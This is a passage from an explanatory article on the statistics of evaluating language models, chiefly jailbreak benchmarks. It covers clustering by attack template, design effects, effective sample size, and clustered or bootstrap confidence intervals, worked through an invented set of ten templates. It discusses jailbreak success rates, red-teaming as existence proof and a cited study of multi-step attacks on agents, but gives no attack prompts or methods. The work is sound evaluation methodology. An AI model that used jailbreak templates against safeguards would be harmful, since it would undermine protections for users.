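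The error is a mismatch between the analysis and the conclusion. Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, observes that psychologists routinely use a random effect for participants but seldom for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly want to generalise over those too. A benchmark report has the same mismatch if its standard error covers 500 particular prompts but its text discusses how safe the model is. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out that treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error. A tester who reports only that a model failed on 30% of these 500 prompts has not committed the fallacy.

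In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ten differently worded prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses to each prompt from each model. Across the same set of responses, the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the model produced. Clustering can therefore be strong for one outcome and almost absent for another, so a value of ρ from one kind of test may not suit a different one.

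Haase and colleagues warn readers about the fixed-effect fallacy, but their own interval for the 36%, from 35.8% to 37.1%, is easy to misread. It seems very narrow for ten prompts. They calculated it by resampling responses within each combination of model and prompt, keeping both fixed, so it shows only how precisely they know the figure for these ten prompts. If they had written another ten, the result could easily have fallen outside the interval.

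### How the attempts entered the sample

Some economists think that researchers adjust for clustering too readily. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that correlation within groups is not enough to require an adjustment, contrary to common belief. In their framework, the estimand is an average over a finite population, and the need to adjust depends on how units were sampled and assigned to treatment.

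Suppose a company has logged a million jailbreak attempts by its users, and a tester draws 500 of them at random to estimate the success rate for the whole log. The binomial standard error is correct even though many of the 500 will share templates and attempts with the same template may nearly always have the same outcome. Every attempt in the log had the same chance of selection, so the sample will contain each template roughly in proportion to its use. Adjusting for clustering would make the confidence interval unnecessarily wide.

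Now suppose the tester first picks ten templates from the log and then draws 50 attempts with each. Once the tester has chosen the ten, most templates have no chance of appearing, and the standard error has to allow for that. The two procedures could produce very similar tables of results. Abadie and colleagues show that the data contain no information about whether the sampling was clustered, so a reader can't work out the right standard error for a benchmark without a description of how the attempts were sampled.

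Abadie and colleagues use census records on 2.6 million people in the United States to show how much over-adjusting can inflate a standard error. In an analysis of college attendance and earnings, the usual clustered standard error, with people grouped by state, was about 23 times the unclustered one. The usual method treats the states in the data as a few from a much larger population of states, but the data included every state. Abadie and colleagues' own method gave a standard error about three times the unclustered one.

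There are also cases in between. If the sample includes a share q of all the groups in the population, then

variance = q × (variance if the sample includes every group) + (1 − q) × (clustered variance).

Abadie and colleagues derive this for a treatment effect, but a standard correction in survey statistics has the same form for a simple average. Applied to the invented benchmark, and ignoring differences between requests, the correction gives a standard error of 1.8 points if the ten templates are the only ones that exist, and 7.3 points if they are a random ten out of thousands. If they are a random half of the 20 templates in circulation, the standard error is √(0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 7.3²), or 5.3 points.

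The way treatments are assigned can require clustering even when the sampling does not. If a tester compares role-play attacks with encoding attacks, every attempt with a given template is on the same side of the comparison. The replicates are then the templates on each side, much as Hurlbert's replicates were places in the lake and not bags of leaves.

This view agrees with the psychologists' argument when a study samples only a tiny share of the population. Judd, Westfall and Kenny have in mind experiments that use a few photographs out of countless possible ones, which makes q almost zero and calls for the full adjustment. The two views differ over a benchmark that includes nearly every attack it is meant to represent, such as all the templates on one website. If the claim were about that website today, Abadie and colleagues' framework would require little or no adjustment for the choice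 of templates. If the claim also covered templates that people will post next year, the benchmark would again be missing most of the population.

### Hand-picked templates, best attacks and single successes

Designers collect jailbreak templates from websites and papers or write their own. They don't draw them at random from all possible templates, and no complete list of those exists. Treating hand-picked templates as random draws is therefore an assumption, and the results can't confirm it. A critic could reasonably go further and say that the population is imaginary and that an interval for its success rate is meaningless.

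The objection does not justify going back to the binomial interval, though. When used for a general claim, that interval assumes 500 separate random draws from the same imaginary population, which is even further from what happened. A tester who rejects the population altogether can still report the success rate on the fixed set, but cannot use it to tell readers how often such attacks succeed in general.

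Psychologists rarely choose their photographs at random either. Judd, Westfall and Kenny describe them as sampled "in some way" from the stimuli researchers might have used instead. On this view, the population is the set of templates the same team could just as well have chosen, and the standard error measures how much the result depends on that choice. It doesn't cover bias in the team's choices. The MLCommons team, for example, kept the attack settings that had worked best in trials, so its results describe strong attacks rather than typical ones. For a claim about attacks in general, the 7.3 points in the invented example are therefore better read as a minimum.

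A tester can avoid some of this difficulty by listing several hundred public templates under a stated rule and drawing from the list at random. The templates drawn are then a real random sample from a defined population, but the conclusions apply only to that list.

Another objection is that an average over templates has little to do with real attacks. Someone who knows that template J succeeds 72% of the time has no reason to use template A, which succeeds 4% of the time. This is correct for a well-informed attacker, and the estimand should change. It could be the success rate of the best template, which is 72% in the invented data, or the share of requests that succeed with at least one of the ten templates, which the table only narrows to between 72% and 100%. For people who copy the first jailbreak they find, an average weighted by how often each template is used would be more suitable.

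The choice of templates affects the best attack's success rate more than the average. Replacing J with another template like A lowers the average by almost seven points and the best rate by twelve, from 72% to 60%. The best rate also tends to rise with the number of templates tried, so a set of 100 templates would probably include one stronger than J. The 72% is also likely to be a slight overestimate, because the highest-scoring template probably benefited from some chance on these 50 requests.

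Many red-teamers want to know whether a model can be made to misbehave, not how often it does, and one example is enough to prove that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues recognise this use of red teaming as an "existence proof" and say that their argument about measurement mostly concerns other work. Independence is irrelevant here, since one real success would prove the point even if every other attempt were a copy of it. But judges make mistakes, so a person should check that the success is real before anyone relies on it.

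An existence proof supports the claim that the model can be jailbroken, but it doesn't support the figure of 30%. The 150 invented successes also don't prove that the model has 150 separate weaknesses, because they came from ten templates, some of which may exploit the same flaw. A developer who fixed whatever lets templates H, I and J through would remove more than half of the successes.

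## How is the effective sample size calculated?

For the claim that "attacks of this kind succeed 30% of the time", the spread between the ten invented templates gives a standard error of 7.3 points, while the binomial formula gives 2.05. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent attempts that would give the same standard error as the related ones. For this claim, the tester's 500 attempts have an effective sample size of about 40.

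### The design effect

The calculation comes from survey statistics. Interviewers save travel by visiting several households in each village, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so twenty households in one village provide less information about a country than twenty scattered across it. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit Leslie Kish with coining the term *design effect* in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the survey's actual sampling design, divided by the variance it would have had with the same number of independent draws.

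*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) has a foreword by Maurice Kendall that derives the usual formula from the variance of a sum. Suppose a family contains m attempts, every outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in the family have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of the m variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, counting each pair in both orders. There are m(m − 1) such ordered pairs, and each has covariance ρσ², so

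variance of the family's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the family's success rate:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the benchmark has several independent families of the same size, the ASR is the average of their success rates, and its variance is this figure divided by the number of families. With n attempts in all,

variance of the ASR = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

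Independent attempts would have a variance of σ²/n, so the expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The ρ in this formula is the intraclass correlation. Two attempts in the same family share only that family's effect, so their correlation equals the fraction of the variance that lies between families.

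If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size is n. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m and the effective sample size is n/m, which is the number of families. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the clustered standard error as a "sliding scale" between these two cases.

Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size, because large families contain many pairs of attempts. A family of 50 contributes 50 variances and 2,450 covariances to the sum. With the correlation of 0.1 that Kaur assumes for illustration, families of 25 attempts have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of attempts.

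*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, reports the whole calculation for real data. The dataset had 20 responses to each of 120 prompts, or 2,400 in all. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, and the effective sample size was 2,400 / 5.90 ≈ 407.

A tester who already has a clustered standard error can find the design effect without estimating ρ, by dividing the clustered standard error by the ordinary one and squaring the result. Miller reports the unsquared ratio for Anthropic models on three benchmarks whose questions come in groups. It was 1.10 for RACE-H and 3.05 for DROP, which both ask several questions about each passage, and 1.88 for MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages. The design effects are therefore about 1.2 for RACE-H, 9.3 for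 DROP and 3.5 for MGSM. DROP's 9,622 questions would be worth a little over 1,000 independent ones.

### Estimating ρ for the invented data

One-way analysis of variance separates the variation between templates from the variation within them, with each successful attempt counted as 1 and each failure as 0. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a health study in Tanzania that used the method, cites evidence that it works well for yes-or-no outcomes as well as continuous measurements.

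The calculation starts with the variation between templates. Each template contributes 50 times the squared difference between its own success rate and the overall rate of 0.30. Template A contributes 50 × (0.04 − 0.30)² = 3.38, template J contributes 8.82, and the ten contributions add up to 24.08. Dividing this total by 9, one less than the number of templates, gives a *between-template mean square* of 2.676.

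For a template with success rate p, the squared differences between its 50 outcomes and p add up to 50p(1 − p). This sum is 1.92 for template A and 10.08 for template J, and the total across all ten templates is 80.92. Dividing this total by 490, the number of attempts minus the number of templates, gives a *within-template mean square* of 0.165.

If the templates were all equally effective, chance alone would make their observed rates differ, and the two mean squares would be about equal. The variance that belongs to the templates themselves comes from the excess:

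variance between templates = (2.676 − 0.165) / 50 = 0.0502.

The intraclass correlation is this variance divided by the total:

ρ = 0.0502 / (0.0502 + 0.165) = 0.233.

The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.233 = 12.4, and the effective sample size is 500 / 12.4, or about 40.

The estimate of ρ is negative when the between-template mean square is smaller than the within-template mean square. Kalton and colleagues note that this often happens in samples, even though a truly negative correlation is unlikely in practice. Analysts usually treat a negative estimate as zero, but with only a few templates, it is weak evidence that the true correlation is zero.

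With a total variance of 0.215 and an effective sample size of 40.2, the standard error is √(0.215 / 40.2) = 0.073, or 7.3 points. The earlier calculation, which used only the ten success rates, gave the same result. The two methods always agree when families are equal in size, so the effective sample size adds no information about precision, but readers can compare it directly with the number of attempts.

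### More requests, same templates

Adding base requests to the invented benchmark increases both the number of attempts and the design effect. The table assumes that ρ stays at 0.233 and the ten templates don't change.

| Requests per template (invented data) | Attempts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 25.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 32.3 |
| 50 | 500 | 40.2 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 42.6 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 42.9 |

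The first 100 attempts are worth 32 independent ones, and the next 49,900 add fewer than 11. As m grows, the design effect approaches mρ, so the effective sample size approaches n / (mρ). Since n / m is the number of templates, the limit is

number of templates / ρ = 10 / 0.233, or about 43.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same formula in the other direction. To get an effective sample size of n₀ from a single family, a tester needs

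n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

attempts, and the number becomes infinite as n₀ρ approaches 1. In the invented benchmark, an overall effective size of 42 means 4.2 for each template, which would take about 155 requests per template. An effective size of 43 is out of reach.

The limit also applies to repeated responses from a model, such as when a tester asks a judge model to assess the same output many times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports tests in which language models judged each item ten times. The correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would have been equivalent to no more than two.

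Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well the design effect predicts the spread of real scores. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, makes school mathematics problems by changing details in templates. The correlation within templates was 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates would give only as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, the scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points if the problems came from ten templates and 2.7 points if they came from 100.

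On problems set aside for the test, the simple formula predicted 2.77 for this ratio, but the measured value was 3.52. Qiu traced the gap to the sets with 100 templates, whose scores were unusually stable because they used a large share of all the templates available. A formula that accounted for the limited supply gave 3.49. The figure of 40 for the invented data does not include this correction.

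### Families of different sizes

Real families are rarely equal in size, and the average size is then the wrong value for m. A family of 40 attempts has 1,560 ordered pairs, more than four times as many as a family of 20, so large families add more to the variance than small ones save. Adding up the pairs over all the families gives

design effect = 1 + (m′ − 1)ρ, where m′ = Σm² / Σm.

This m′ is the expected size of the family that a randomly chosen attempt belongs to. Kalton and colleagues give the example of five villages with 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 sampled households. The average village has 20 sampled households, but m′ is 26. With ρ at 0.05, using m′ gives a design effect of 2.25 instead of 1.95.

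The gap between the two averages can be much larger. Lynn and Gabler (2005), in the journal *Survey Methodology*, compared them for national samples in the European Social Survey. Norway's areas varied widely in size, with a simple average of 18.7 people and a weighted average of 44.1. If ρ were 0.05, the simple average would give a design effect of 1.9 and the weighted average 3.2.

Suppose the tester of the invented benchmark had sent 275 attempts through one template and 25 through each of the other nine. There would still be 500 attempts and an average of 50 per template, but m′ would be 162.5. With the same ρ, the effective sample size would be about 13. Much of this loss occurs because the overall success rate gives one template more than half the weight. If the tester averaged the ten template success rates instead, the effective sample size would be about 38.

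Unequal families also require a change to the analysis of variance. When estimating ρ, the divisor of 50 becomes

m₀ = (n − Σm² / n) / (G − 1),

where G is the number of families. It is easy to confuse m₀ with m′. For the five villages, m₀ is 18.5, lower than the simple average, whereas m′ is higher. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a study of AI systems that check an action before another system carries it out, puts m₀ into the design effect as well. In one test with 31 cases from 17 tasks, this gave an effective size of 21 when ρ was 0.60. Working back from those figures, m′ must be about 2.3, which would make the effective size 17 or 18.

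### Templates crossed with requests

The calculation so far ignores the base requests that the ten templates share. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* describes the equivalent problem in studies where the same raters score every participant. These studies need a two-way model, whereas a one-way model suits studies with different raters for each participant.

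In a two-way model, an attempt's outcome is the overall success rate plus an effect of its template, an effect of its request and a residual. The residual covers everything else, including random variation in the model's responses and any tendency for a particular request to work unusually well in a particular template. With T templates, R requests and one response to each combination, the ASR averages over T template effects, R request effects and TR residuals. Its variance is therefore

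(template variance / T) + (request variance / R) + (residual variance / TR).

Dividing each variance by the total turns it into a share, and the effective sample size is

1 / (template share / T + request share / R + residual share / TR).

The table of invented results doesn't give the request share, so suppose it is 0.10. The template share is 0.233, which leaves 0.667 for the residual, and the effective sample size is

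1 / (0.233 / 10 + 0.10 / 50 + 0.667 / 500) = 37.5.

If the request share were zero, the formula would give 40, as before. With these template totals, the request share can be at most about 0.37, which happens when every template succeeds on the easiest requests first. The effective size would then be about 31. Requests matter less than templates here because the results average over 50 requests but only ten templates. Even with unlimited requests, the effective size could not exceed 43 with ten templates. If the number of templates were unlimited instead, the limit for 50 requests and a request share of 0.10 would be 500.

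Testers who keep the whole grid of results can estimate the shares of variance from the mean squares for templates, requests and the residual. To estimate the template variance, they subtract the residual mean square from the template mean square and divide the result by R. For the request variance, they subtract the residual mean square from the request mean square and divide by T. The one-way method instead subtracts the within-template mean square, which includes request effects. With a request share of 0.10, this changes the template variance in the invented example by less than 1%.

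### How well can ten templates determine ρ?

*How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to treatments, warns that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise, especially with few groups. With only ten templates, the effective sample size of 40 needs its own uncertainty interval.

The usual interval for ρ starts with F, the between-template mean square divided by the within-template one. For the invented data, F is 2.676 / 0.165 = 16.2. An equivalent formula for the intraclass correlation is

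ρ = (F − 1) / (F + m − 1).

Standard tables of the F distribution show how much F can vary by chance with 9 and 490 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is F divided by 2.14, or about 7.6, and the upper limit is F multiplied by 3.35, or about 54. Putting these limits into the formula gives an interval for ρ from 0.12 to 0.52.

The corresponding design effects are 6.7 and 26, so the effective sample size could be from 19 to 75. This interval is approximate because it assumes normally distributed effects, while the outcomes are binary. The evidence still rules out an effective sample size close to 500.

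As with PAIR's three templates, more requests would barely narrow the interval. Qiu found a similar problem with small pilot studies. When a pilot used six original questions, the middle 90% of its predictions for the spread of scores ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. With fifteen questions, they ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high.

A tester can also take ρ from earlier tests. Kish and colleagues recommend reusing ρ rather than the design effect, because the design effect depends on the size of the families. They call ρ "portable", but only between similar variables and similar samples. In a jailbreak benchmark with ten templates and 50 requests, the rough ρ of 0.02 found earlier for PAIR's templates would give an effective sample size of about 250, and the ρ of 0.43 for the code attack would give 23.

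### Two scales for ρ

The ρ of 0.50 calculated earlier from Van Doren and Ford's variances is on the log-odds scale, where chance has a fixed variance of 3.29. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* lists this as a common way to calculate ρ for binary outcomes. It is a valid measure of clustering, but the design effect uses a different ρ, the correlation between the recorded ones and zeros, because its derivation is based on the variance of those outcomes.

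In the invented data, the variance between the templates' log-odds is about 1.5 after subtracting the part due to chance. On the log-odds scale, ρ is therefore about 1.5 / (1.5 + 3.29), or 0.32, compared with 0.233 on the probability scale. Using 0.32 in the design effect gives an effective sample size of 30 instead of 40.

The mistake is more serious when attacks rarely succeed. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out that ρ for binary outcomes depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose the templates' log-odds are normally distributed with the same variance of about 1.5, but the average success rate is 2% instead of 30%. ρ is still 0.32 on the log-odds scale but falls to about 0.05 on the probability scale. The effective sample size of 500 attempts through ten templates is then about 145, but an analyst who used the log-odds figure would report 30.

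Templates can matter a lot even when ρ is low on the probability scale. In the 2% example, the best templates have many times the odds of success of the worst, but their success rates are so close to zero that the differences account for little of the total variance.

### Other quantities with the same name

Some authors use "effective sample size" for the number of families. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts derived from 1,452 underlying harms. To avoid pseudoreplication, the study averages results within 1,410 clusters and analyses those averages, under the heading "Effective Sample Size". This method is sound, but 1,410 would be the effective sample size only if all prompts in a cluster had the same result. If the clusters were equal in size and ρ were 0.233, the effective sample size would be about 4,200.

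*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, uses the standard formula but probably with the wrong correlation. It has about 45 questions for each of 118 rules and reports a ρ of about 0.90, which gives an effective sample size of about 130. But the standard deviation of accuracy between rules averages only 0.222, which implies a ρ of about 0.24 for individual questions at an overall accuracy of 75%.

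The figure of 0.90 looks like the reliability of a rule's *average* score. Averaging over 45 questions removes most of the random noise, so the remaining variation mostly reflects real differences between rules, even if the questions within a rule agree only moderately. With a ρ of 0.24, the effective size would be about 450. The reported 130 is too low because it overstates the clustering, but 450 is still far below the raw count of more than 5,000 questions, which ignores clustering.

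*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates an effective sample size for AI judges, not prompts. When judges make the same errors, nine verdicts provide less information than nine independent ones. The study calculates the effective number of judges in two ways. One uses Kish's formula with the average correlation between pairs of judges, and the other divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, a measure of how strongly they are correlated overall. The methods agree when every pair has the same correlation but can differ otherwise. Neither result can replace an effective number of attempts, because both describe only the panel of judges.

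### One set of attempts, several effective sizes

An effective sample size describes the precision of one estimate. Kendall's foreword likewise notes that each variable in a survey has its own design effect, so the survey as a whole doesn't have one. The three claims about the invented benchmark therefore have different effective sample sizes, even though they use the same 500 attempts. The table compares each claim's standard error with the binomial one.

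| Claim (invented data) | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| These 500 prompts | 0 to 2 points | 500 or more |
| These ten templates, any harmful request | 1.8 to 4.2 points | About 120 to 650 |
| Attacks of this kind, any harmful request | 7.3 to 8.5 points | About 30 to 40 |

An effective sample size above 500 can be correct. In the earlier example, where 400 prompts always gave the same result and only 100 could vary, the standard error for the fixed set was one percentage point. Matching that precision would take 2,100 independent attempts with a 30% success rate.

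The choice of groups also depends on the claim. Qiu grouped the math questions in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty. The correlation within these groups was 0.40, and the design effect predicted the spread of scores fairly well when whole groups entered or left the sample. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the ordinary confidence intervals were already wide enough. The same applies to a jailbreak benchmark that always includes 24 requests for each kind of harm. Requests about the same harm may have similar outcomes, but this increases the standard error only if another version of the benchmark could cover different harms.

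Changing the outcome can change ρ as well. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for success on a single attempt but 0.28 for at least one success in sixteen. ρ also differs between models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ within repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of the 129 AI systems tested. For a sample of 20 tasks from each of several repositories, the design effect would be about 1.1 for a system at the low end and 2.4 for one at the high end.

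## How should the interval be computed when the families are known?

An analyst who knows which template produced each attempt can calculate an interval without estimating ρ, which the effective sample size requires. For the claim that "attacks of this kind succeed 30% of the time", the invented data give a 95% interval from about 13% to 47%. The binomial interval, 26% to 34%, is about a quarter as wide. The standard methods work well with hundreds of families, but a jailbreak benchmark may have only ten.

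### The clustered standard error

Miller starts with the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for pairs of attempts in the same family:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ).

Here n is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the score of attempt i (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), and s̄ is the overall success rate. The sum covers every ordered pair of different attempts, i and j, from the same family.

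Each product is positive if both attempts succeeded or both failed, and negative if only one succeeded. When family membership makes no difference, the products roughly cancel and leave the ordinary standard error. When attempts in the same family tend to have the same outcome, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the standard error increases. The formula allows ρ to differ between families but assumes that the families are independent of each other.

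There is a quicker way to do the calculation by hand. At the overall rate of 30%, each invented template should produce 15 successes in 50 attempts. Template J produced 36, which is 21 too many, and template A produced 2, which is 13 too few. Squaring these differences for all ten templates and adding them up gives 1,204, so

clustered standard error = √1,204 / 500 = 0.069,

or 6.9 points. The spread between the ten template success rates gave 7.3 points earlier. The two figures differ because Miller's formula in effect divides by the number of families, whereas the usual standard deviation divides by one less. This hardly matters for the benchmarks Miller analysed, which have 588 groups of questions (DROP), 1,045 (RACE-H) and 250 (MGSM). With ten families, Miller's figure is 5% too low, and with three it is 18% too low.

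Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H. Those ratios are for Anthropic models from 2024, and they may differ for newer models. For the invented data, the ratio is 3.4 with Miller's formula and 3.6 with the corrected clustered standard error of 7.3 points.

When families are nested in larger groups, the analyst should normally cluster by the largest group the study sampled. In Van Doren and Ford's data, for example, each red-teamer wrote several pairs of prompts. Clustering by red-teamer accounts for similarity within pairs and between pairs by the same person, but it leaves only 26 clusters.

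### From standard error to interval

The usual multiplier of 1.96 suits benchmarks with many families. With few families, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so the interval needs a larger multiplier from the *t distribution*. The multiplier depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which here is the number of families minus one. For ten templates, it is 2.26:

30 ± 2.26 × 7.3 = 13.5% to 46.5%.

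Lazic's interval for two rats was so wide for the same reason. Two averages leave one degree of freedom, which makes the multiplier 12.7.

The multiplier of 2.26 assumes that the templates have roughly equal weight. In the earlier variation where one template had 275 of the 500 attempts, the overall rate would vary about as much as an average of three equally weighted templates, so nine degrees of freedom would be too many. Averaging the ten template rates would avoid the problem, as long as the claim is about that equally weighted average.

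### Resampling whole families

The *cluster bootstrap* replaces the formula with a simulation. For the invented benchmark, it works like this:

1. Draw ten templates at random from the ten in the benchmark, with replacement, so that some may come up several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all 50 attempts for each template drawn, and count them again each time the template comes up.
3. Calculate the success rate of the resulting 500 attempts.
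4. Repeat these steps several thousand times. The middle 95% of the success rates is the interval.

An ordinary bootstrap draws individual attempts instead. That breaks up the families and gives almost the same interval as the binomial formula.

For the invented data, the cluster bootstrap gives a standard error of 6.9 points, the same as Miller's formula, and an interval from about 17% to 44%. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that includes a cluster bootstrap. The user has to specify which attempts belong to the same cluster, and the paper describes no correction for having few clusters.

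Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, used the method in a test of whether AI models protect people from rental scams. They wrote 20 scenarios and made 15 versions of each, three legitimate and twelve fraudulent. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 20 scenarios with replacement and kept every version of each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a warning or other protective advice in 58 of the 240 scam conversations, or 24.2%, with an interval from 13.3% to 37.1%. The binomial formula would have given about 19% to 30%.

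For GPT-4.1-mini, the cluster bootstrap gave an interval of 44.6% to 55.4%, slightly narrower than the binomial formula's interval of about 44% to 56%. Every scenario has the same twelve kinds of scam conversation. If a model nearly always intervenes in some kinds and rarely in others, its results vary a lot within each scenario, but the scenarios have similar averages. Accounting for clustering can therefore reduce the standard error when the families have the same balanced mix of cases.

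### Why few families cause trouble

Suppose the invented benchmark had used only templates D, E and F, which succeeded 16%, 20% and 28% of the time, for an average of 21.3%. Miller's formula with the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval from about 16% to 27%, which excludes the 30% average of all ten templates. The three templates happen to have similar success rates, and their results don't show that templates as weak as A or as strong as J exist. The cluster bootstrap has the same weakness because it only resamples the templates that were tested. A t interval based on the same three templates extends from about 6% to 37%, which includes the 30% average.

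If template success rates followed a normal distribution and every template had the same number of attempts, the shortfall would depend only on the number of templates. The last column of this table shows how often a nominal 95% interval, computed with Miller's formula and a multiplier of 1.96, would contain the true rate.

| Families | Correct multiplier (t distribution) | Actual coverage without correction |
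|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 75% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 93% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 94% |

Qiu measured coverage on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of templated mathematics problems. Qiu drew 1,000 samples of 100 problems each and counted how often the interval contained the model's score on the whole pool.

| Templates | Problems per template | Ordinary interval | Cluster bootstrap |
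|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the cluster bootstrap did much better than the ordinary interval, but it still missed the true value 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Coverage may have been lower than the 90% in the previous table because the ten templates were split across three levels of difficulty, with only three or four at each level.

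The cluster bootstrap's coverage can fall sharply with even fewer groups. In Qiu's samples of 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it was 91% with eight code repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With only one repository, every bootstrap round draws the same tasks, so the interval has no width.

Confidence intervals can be inaccurate for small benchmarks even without clustering. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. In their simulations, a 95% interval for 100 independent questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When they simulated small benchmarks with clustered questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage. Only a Bayesian model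 that included the clusters gave correct coverage among the methods they compared.

The simulation was a hard test for the clustered standard error because its settings imply an average ρ of about 0.6, much higher than the 0.233 in the invented data. It was an easier test for the Bayesian model, which assumed the same distributions that had generated the simulated data. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from a different distribution, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual intervals. Their comparison did not include a t interval based on cluster averages.

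They also point out that the usual interval can include impossible values. Its lower limit is negative whenever the measured rate is below 1 / (1 + N/1.96²), where N is the number of independent results. With an effective sample size of 40, this happens at success rates below about 9%. One remedy is to calculate the interval in log-odds and convert it back into percentages. With the t multiplier, this gives about 16% to 49% for the invented data.

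### Corrections for few families

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered questions like these. Econometricians have several for clustered data in general, and MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb's guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) covers them. Qiu cites the guide for the finding that clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters.

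The simplest correction multiplies Miller's standard error by √(G / (G − 1)), where G is the number of families, and takes the critical value for the interval from the t distribution. In the invented data, this raises the standard error from 6.9 points to 7.3 and gives the interval of 13% to 47%. A more elaborate correction, CR2, adjusts for each cluster's influence on the estimate. It is useful for regressions and clusters of unequal size, but gives the same standard error of 7.3 points for a plain average over families of equal size.

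The *wild cluster bootstrap* keeps every family in the sample and randomly changes the signs of their differences from a hypothesized success rate. To test whether the true rate could be 20%, for example, the analyst subtracts 20% from each family's rate, then gives each difference a 50% chance of having its sign reversed. Repeating this many times shows how far from zero the average difference could be by chance if 20% were correct. If the actual average is among the most extreme 5%, the analyst rejects 20%. The 95% interval contains every rate that this test does not reject.

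Ten templates have only 1,024 possible patterns of heads and tails, so the analyst can check them all. For the invented data, the interval is again about 13% to 47%. The agreement is reassuring because the coin-flip method doesn't require template rates to follow a normal distribution. It does assume that they are spread symmetrically around their average, which is only roughly true here.

The wild cluster bootstrap also needs a minimum number of families. With five, there are 32 patterns, and two of them always give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test can therefore never reject a rate at the 5% level, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 100%. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) shows that wild bootstrap tests can keep false positives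 close to the intended rate with a small number of large clusters, but its proof is for a more complicated kind of regression and requires further conditions.

None of these corrections adds information about templates outside the benchmark. Qiu gets that information from other data, by estimating ρ in a pilot study or from earlier results and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. In the samples with shared templates or repositories, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench Verified, even with a single repository. (The figures are for success on a single attempt.)

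The method would be harder to use for jailbreaks, where estimates of ρ are scarce and vary widely. For the invented benchmark, the interval would be 24% to 36% with the rough ρ of 0.02 from PAIR's templates, but 11% to 49% with the 0.43 from the code attack.

With three or four families, it may be better not to give an interval for attacks in general. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, studied how to detect attacks that spread malicious instructions to an AI agent over many steps. The main experiment had only three or four distinct tasks. Corll warns that running four models on three tasks does not produce a sample of twelve, because runs of the same task share its structure, and says that a bootstrap should resample tasks. Corll gave no interval for the main result because it would have covered nearly the whole range of possible values. More runs of the same tasks would not have helped,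 and a search of other benchmarks found no suitable new tasks. A tester with three jailbreak templates can likewise report each template's success rate and limit the claim to those three.

### Templates crossed with requests

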